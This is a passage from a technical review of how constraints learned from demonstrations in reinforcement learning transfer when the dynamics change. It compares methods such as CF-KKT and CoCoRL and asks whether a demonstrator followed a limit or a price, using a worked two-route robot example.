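ε = (2/η) max { (λ′ d sin θ)², 2ε₁/σ }

so the loss still depends on the tilt and the error in the way that Yue and colleagues describe. The result rests on several assumptions:

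- The true cost function is the same in the source and the target.
- Every policy visits each state that offers a cost-free action with at least some minimum frequency. In practice, this usually means that the agent must start in random places or that the dynamics are very noisy.
- The agent receives an entropy bonus.
- The agent uses the target's own optimal multiplier for the true cost. Since the same multiplier applies to the learned cost, the theorem counts even a harmless difference in scale as an error.

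The theorem fits soft constraints better than hard ones, although Yue and colleagues present it as a result about hard constraints. With an entropy bonus and a finite multiplier, the agent takes every available action with some positive probability, including the forbidden ones.

The constants also make the bound very loose. For example, the formulas give η = 0.001 and a σ of about 10⁻¹⁴ for a problem with three states, two actions, γ = 0.9, an entropy weight of 1, rewards that are at most 1 in size and differ by at most 1, and a minimum visit frequency of 0.1. The bound then multiplies any gap in the source by about 5 × 10¹⁷. A designer can use the theorem to see what the loss depends on, but not to judge whether a particular transfer is acceptable.

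### Planning for the wrong dynamics

Even a correct constraint can fail if the agent trains in a simulator that doesn't match the target environment. Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, warn that a policy can satisfy its constraint in training and easily violate it once deployed. In the two-route example, a robot that trains at p = 0.15 learns to take the short route on 67 per cent of trips. If the real ground has p = 0.20, its expected cost is 0.133 against a budget of 0.10. Sun, He and colleagues propose training the policy to satisfy the constraint despite such a mismatch.

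Xu and Liu (2024), in *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Misspecification*, address the same concern in constraint learning. They represent the effect of wrong dynamics as an opponent acting against the agent. The agent learns a policy robust to this opponent, and the learner then adjusts the constraint until the policy matches the demonstrations. In their experiments, a mismatch between training and deployment made ordinary learned constraints much less reliable and led to unsafe movements.

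A robust policy gives up some reward for this protection. If the opponent can raise p from 0.20 to 0.25, the robot can take the short route on at most 40 per cent of trips, for a return of 7.6 instead of 8. It stays within budget for any p up to 0.25, but at p = 0.50 its expected cost is twice the budget.

Matching a robust policy to the demonstrations could also make the constraint too lax. A demonstrator who knows that p is 0.20 takes the short route half the time. A learner that assumes the demonstrator was planning for a p of 0.25 would infer a cost of only 0.8 per slip. Yue and colleagues describe the approach as limited to a predefined, narrow range of dynamics and regard transfer to new environments as largely unexplored.

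Qadri and colleagues suggest removing the effect of the dynamics from the constraint instead. The designer would collect demonstrations under several dynamics, learn a forbidden set from each, and keep only the states that all of the sets forbid. Each learned set is a tube that contains the failure set, so their intersection contains it too. The method works best when the dynamics lead to failure from different states, as with winds from opposite directions. For the car and the wall, the dry-road tube lies inside the icy one, so adding demonstrations on ice doesn't shrink the forbidden set.

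Intersections also accumulate mistakes. If each of five learned sets leaves out a different 2 per cent of the obstacle, their intersection leaves out 10 per cent.

They also suggest learning the constraint from features that don't depend on the dynamics. For example, a constraint that uses the car's distance from the wall but not its speed can't represent a stopping distance. Demonstrations of slow approaches would show that every distance above zero is allowed, so the constraint would forbid only the wall itself.

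### Errors in the learner's own model of the dynamics

Zhang and colleagues test this kind of restriction in their work on Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT). In one variant, the designer specifies the form of the constraint and the learner estimates a single number, such as a position limit or the squared radius of an obstacle. The learner fits its dynamics model to one demonstration, then looks for the number that makes the demonstration closest to optimal.

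The estimate for a quadcopter's obstacle matched the true value of 64, and the estimate for a swimming robot's obstacle was 0.0484 instead of 0.04. For the Ant, the estimated limit was −2.05 instead of −3. Both errors are conservative, since they keep the robots farther from the forbidden region than necessary. An earlier method, ICSDICE, estimated the Ant's limit as −3.99, which would let it go almost one unit too far.

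Since the learner fits its own model of the dynamics, Zhang and colleagues also analyse what happens when that model is slightly wrong. Let ψ be the model's parameters, and let z be the recovered solution, which includes the constraint's parameter and all the multipliers. If ψ changes by a small amount Δψ, then

‖Δz‖ ≤ K ‖Δψ‖ + a term of order ‖Δψ‖²

K depends on how the optimality conditions respond to changes in z and ψ. The result requires a smooth model and conditions that determine z uniquely near the solution. It also excludes borderline cases, such as when a demonstrator touches the limit but gains nothing from being there.

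The bound is local, so it covers only small errors in the learner's model of the source, and it doesn't specify how small they must be. It doesn't cover a move to a target with different dynamics. It therefore implies only that a sufficiently accurate model of the source leads to an estimate close to the one the true dynamics would give. The constraint is meaningful under different dynamics because the designer chose a position limit.

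Results for reward learning are less encouraging. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that none of the standard models of a demonstrator is robust to misspecified transition dynamics. This is compatible with the bound for CF-KKT, which limits how fast the estimate can change with the model but still allows it to change.

The bound doesn't cover the main version of CF-KKT, which represents the constraint as a neural network. This version trains the network to give a high average cost to each of the simulated higher-reward trajectories, which last 24 steps. On the Half-Cheetah, none of these trajectories had broken the position limit after one step, but 83 per cent were beyond it at the last step. Because the cost is averaged over all the steps, the network can also learn to assign costs to permitted states that lead towards a violation. Those states depend on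 the learned dynamics, so the network may learn part of the tube along with the failure set.

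## Whether the demonstrator had a limit or a price

Calling the frozen penalty a failure assumes that the demonstrator obeyed a limit. The demonstrator may instead have weighed harm against reward at a fixed rate. Someone who would accept one slip to save 20 steps on dry ground may accept the same trade in the mud. If so, the frozen penalty is still correct in the mud, and a robot would be wrong to enforce the old budget there.

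### What stays fixed when the dynamics change

Both hypotheses use the same reward r and cost function c.

- **Price:** in every environment, the demonstrator maximises J(π, r) − wJ(π, c) with the same w. The exchange rate between reward and harm stays fixed, and the amount of harm varies.
- **Limit:** in every environment, the demonstrator maximises J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ ε with the same ε. Harm stays within the budget, and the exchange rate λ* varies.

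Researchers use the term "soft constraint" for both limits and prices. Liu and colleagues use it for a limit, while *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) uses it for a price, attaching a penalty to each soft constraint and having the agent minimise the sum of the penalties.

In the two-route example, the robot's behaviour with a weight of 20 and with a budget of 0.10 now serves as a prediction about each kind of demonstrator:

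| Dynamics | Short trips, price of 20 | Short trips, limit of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Source: p = 0.20 | any share | 50% |
| p = 0.15 | always | 67% |
| p = 0.50 | never | 20% |
| Mud | always | 50% |
| p = 0.05 | always | always |

In the source environment, a demonstrator who takes the short route half the time could be following either a limit or a fixed penalty. If the demonstrator always chooses the best route, the penalty has to be exactly 20 to explain this behaviour, which is some evidence for a limit. If people choose a little randomly, that evidence disappears, because some penalty can explain any share of short trips. With the entropy bonus that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume, the constrained and penalised problems have the same single solution, so no number of demonstrations in the source environment can show which problem the demonstrator was solving.

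A few trips under other conditions can show whether the demonstrator had a limit or a price. At p = 0.15, a single detour rules out a price of 20. If a demonstrator with a limit chooses its route independently on each trip, it has only a 4 per cent chance of taking the short route eight times in a row. In the mud, it has a 3 per cent chance of taking it five times in a row. At p = 0.05, both demonstrators always take the short route, so those trips can't distinguish them.

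When the demonstrator's choices are partly random, the number of trips needed to tell a limit from a price depends on the conditions. With an entropy weight of 1 and p = 0.15, the price hypothesis predicts 73 per cent short trips and the limit hypothesis predicts 67 per cent. About 300 trips would be needed on average to make one hypothesis 20 times as likely as the other. In the mud, the predictions are 98 and 50 per cent, and about five trips are enough. A large increase in the difficulty of avoiding the hazard therefore makes a better test than a slight change in the hazard.

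A limit of zero is harder to establish. If the short route always enters the hazard, a demonstrator who takes it when the detour is muddy has no such limit. But a demonstrator who takes the muddy detour may have a price of 8 or more instead of a limit. Taking the detour wouldn't prove a limit however deep the mud was, because a high enough price would lead to the same choice.

Even if the demonstrator had a price, the fixed penalty is correct only if the learner has found that price. A demonstrator who always takes the detour at p = 0.20 could have any price above 20. If the true price is higher than 21, a learner that settles on 21 will be too lax under some other dynamics.

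Some demonstrators fall between having a limit and having a price, because each additional slip matters more to them than the last. Suppose one such demonstrator counts the harm as 100 times the square of the expected number of slips per trip. This person also takes the short route half the time in the source, but takes it 89 per cent of the time at p = 0.15, 8 per cent at p = 0.50 and always in the mud.

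### Demonstrations from several tasks

Changing the task can also separate the hypotheses, even under the same dynamics. If the penalty for each step were 2 instead of 1, the detour would lose 8 more than the short route, as it does in the mud, and the demonstrators would again behave differently. Demonstrations of several tasks under one set of dynamics can therefore help, and most work on learning shared constraints uses them.

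Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) give an early method in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. They note that if a constraint is treated as a penalty, it is unclear whether a movement avoided the penalty or served the task. They therefore assume that the task's cost function and the dynamics are known, and that the constraint is hard. Any trajectory with a lower cost than the demonstrator's must then violate the constraint. Their algorithm samples such trajectories and looks for a set of forbidden cells such that every sampled trajectory enters at least one and no demonstration enters any.

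This inference depends on the demonstrator having a limit. A demonstrator with a price may pass up a trajectory with higher reward because the gain is too small to justify the harm. The algorithm would then forbid that harm in every task, including those where the demonstrator would have accepted it.

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* extends the game between costs and policies to several tasks. Kim and colleagues give each task its own reward and multiplier, and assume that all tasks share the same dynamics and constraint. Using separate multipliers assumes that the demonstrator had a limit, since a demonstrator with a price would have the same multiplier in every task. A learner could fit the data with separate multipliers and with a shared one, then compare the fits, but the paper's aim was to stop the learner from forbidding everything that one demonstrator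 happened not to do.

The test used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through at a cost of 1 per step. The ten tasks had different starting points and goals. When the learner had demonstrations from all ten tasks, it approximately recovered the walls, and its policies matched the demonstrators' reward and violations. When it had demonstrations from only one task, it inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a separate constraint from each task and then taking the average or maximum of the ten didn't work either.

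The theoretical conditions for generalising to new tasks are demanding. One guarantee assumes that tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. It requires about 4,000 tasks, up to a constant factor, for tasks of 100 steps, 1,000 candidate cost functions, an error of 10 in total cost and 95 per cent confidence.

Another result is stated too strongly. According to it, demonstrators who all use their full budget determine the cost function up to scale if there are as many different demonstrators as state-action pairs. But the proof compares differences between occupancy measures, and adding a constant to the cost function doesn't affect those comparisons. With discounting, adding shaping terms doesn't affect them either, so more tasks under the same dynamics can't remove the shaping terms that cause trouble when the dynamics change.

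### A safe set without known rewards

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the learner knows each task's reward. Its method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), needs only demonstrations that stay within the same unknown limits, though the costs must be weighted sums of known features, such as how often a car speeds.

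CoCoRL records the expected discounted total of each feature for every demonstrated policy. It then allows any policy whose totals are a weighted average of the recorded ones. If every demonstration has a cost of at most ε, then every allowed policy does too and is therefore safe. Without further assumptions, no larger set is guaranteed to be safe.

The paper also proves two results against using IRL here. Both proofs use a single state with two actions, each of which the agent may take at most half the time, so the only permitted behaviour is to choose each action with probability one half.

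- IRL must give both actions the same reward to make the coin toss optimal. Always taking the first action is then optimal too, and it breaks a limit. So IRL cannot guarantee safety.
- Suppose one task rewards both actions equally, and another gives the second action 1 more. The demonstrator tosses a coin in both. No shared penalty can explain this, because it would have to make the actions equal in both tasks, even if the learner knows the rewards.

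An entropy bonus avoids the first result by removing the tie, but it does not avoid the second. Kim and colleagues reply that the second result doesn't apply to their method, because each task has its own multiplier. That works for these two tasks, but it would fail if a third task gave the first action 1 more unit of reward, since a single cost function would then need a negative multiplier. The example has two limits, and one cost function cannot represent both.

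These proofs show that a price cannot always imitate a limit. They give no reason to think that a particular demonstrator has a limit.

The first experiments used 10-by-10 grids with 20 goals, 10 cells with limits on how often the agent could visit them, and 100 random seeds. Lindner and colleagues compared CoCoRL with three versions of IRL, one of which was given the rewards and learned a shared penalty. They tested the methods in the original environment, with new goals, and with new dynamics, where the share of random moves fell from 20 per cent to zero. Only CoCoRL was safe in all three settings.

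The last test comes closer to isolating a change in dynamics than the 2025 comparison by Yue and colleagues, because the goals came from the same distribution as before. But the IRL methods often broke the limits in the original environment too, so their failure after the change can't all be due to the dynamics.

In the driving experiments, a car crossed a four-way intersection. It was allowed to speed or follow too closely in at most 20 per cent of steps, leave the road in at most 10 per cent and collide in at most 5 per cent. In one test, the learner saw only left and right turns and then had to drive straight on. In another, the surrounding drivers changed from defensive to aggressive, which changed the transition dynamics because the other cars are part of the environment.

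CoCoRL stayed safe in both tests and earned high returns with about 200 demonstrations. When its optimiser found no policy in the safe set, it used a default controller that stopped before the intersection and earned nothing. IRL earned decent returns and usually avoided crashes, but it violated speed limits and safe distances when they conflicted with the reward. It violated the constraints much more often when its penalty was combined with a new reward. Lindner and colleagues say this was probably because the penalty was no longer the right size.

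Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL only replays past behaviour and may do badly on new tasks. The grid results partly support this objection. When the dynamics did not change, CoCoRL did exactly as well as choosing the best demonstrated policy. The features in the grid tests recorded every state and action, so no average of the demonstrations could beat the best single one. In the driving tests, the features covered only the four kinds of bad event, which left the car free to take a new route.

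The choice of features also matters when the dynamics change. The safety proof still holds if the costs and limits stay the same, because it concerns only the feature totals. But there may be no policy with acceptable totals under the new dynamics. In the two-route example, if the features include the number of attempted steps, CoCoRL would reject the muddy detour because no demonstration took 12 attempts.

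In all of these experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Lindner and colleagues, the simulated demonstrators had limits by design, and each learner's demonstrations all came from one set of dynamics. The results show that these methods can learn from someone who has a limit, but they can't show whether human drivers treat the speed limit as a limit or speed more when they are late.

*ConTraIRL* (2026) varies the dynamics during learning. In one set of tests, a robot arm feeds a simulated person, gives them a drink or scratches an itch, with a pillar in one of ten positions, which makes 30 combinations. Villin and colleagues also choose the dynamics for their demonstrations. Both papers learn a reward that should transfer, but fitting both a price and a limit to data like theirs could show which one the demonstrator had.

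### Choosing a default after one environment

A designer with demonstrations from only one environment has to guess whether the demonstrator had a limit or a fixed penalty, and the two possible mistakes lose different amounts of value. In this table, value is the reward minus 20 per slip, and the value lost is how far a choice falls short of the best one available.

| Dynamics | Demonstrator had a price, robot enforces a limit | Demonstrator had a limit, robot keeps the price |
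|---|---|---|
| p = 0.15 | 0.33 of value lost per trip | slips on 15% of trips instead of 10% |
| p = 0.50 | 1.2 of value lost per trip | within the limit, but 0.8 of reward lost per trip |
| Mud | 2 of value lost per trip | slips on 20% of trips instead of 10% |
| p = 0.05 | no loss | no loss |

The main argument for assuming a limit is that, if the learned cost is correct, the robot never causes more expected harm than the demonstrator did in the source. Mistakes are also easier to notice with a limit, because a robot that takes too many detours arrives late, whereas a robot with only a penalty has no stated level of harm to check. Ramirez and colleagues add that lowering a penalty weight relaxes a requirement but can pass for routine tuning, while raising a limit is a visible change. Chou and colleagues think a penalty is the wrong way to represent collisions.

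But wrongly assuming a limit can greatly reduce reward. If the detour loses D more reward than the short route at p = 0.20, and D is above 4, the mistake reduces reward by (D − 4)/2 per trip, and this loss grows without bound as the mud gets deeper. A limit is also not always more cautious than a price. At p = 0.50, the robot with a limit slips on 10 per cent of trips, although a demonstrator with a price of 20 would never take the risk.

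A price is the more natural assumption for preferences and for rough measures of harm with no obvious threshold. Ramirez and colleagues accept this and say that a constraint may draw a sharper line between acceptable and unacceptable than the problem justifies. A price also ranks the options even when none meets the old limit.

The two mistakes are hard to compare without assigning a numerical penalty to breaking the limit, which someone with a strict limit would refuse to do. If the designer assigns one anyway and considers both hypotheses equally likely, enforcing the limit is better in the mud when the penalty for each violation is more than 60, three times the penalty the demonstrator appeared to use.

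When harm matters more than lost reward, the designer can keep the old penalty of 20 and also enforce the limit of 0.10. The total weight on slips can then rise above 20 but never fall below it. The robot takes the short route on 67 per cent of trips at p = 0.15, on none at p = 0.50 and on half in the mud. In each case it slips no more often than either kind of demonstrator would. Using both loses 0.8 of reward per trip at p = 0.50 if the demonstrator had a limit, and 2 of value per trip in the mud if the demonstrator had a price.
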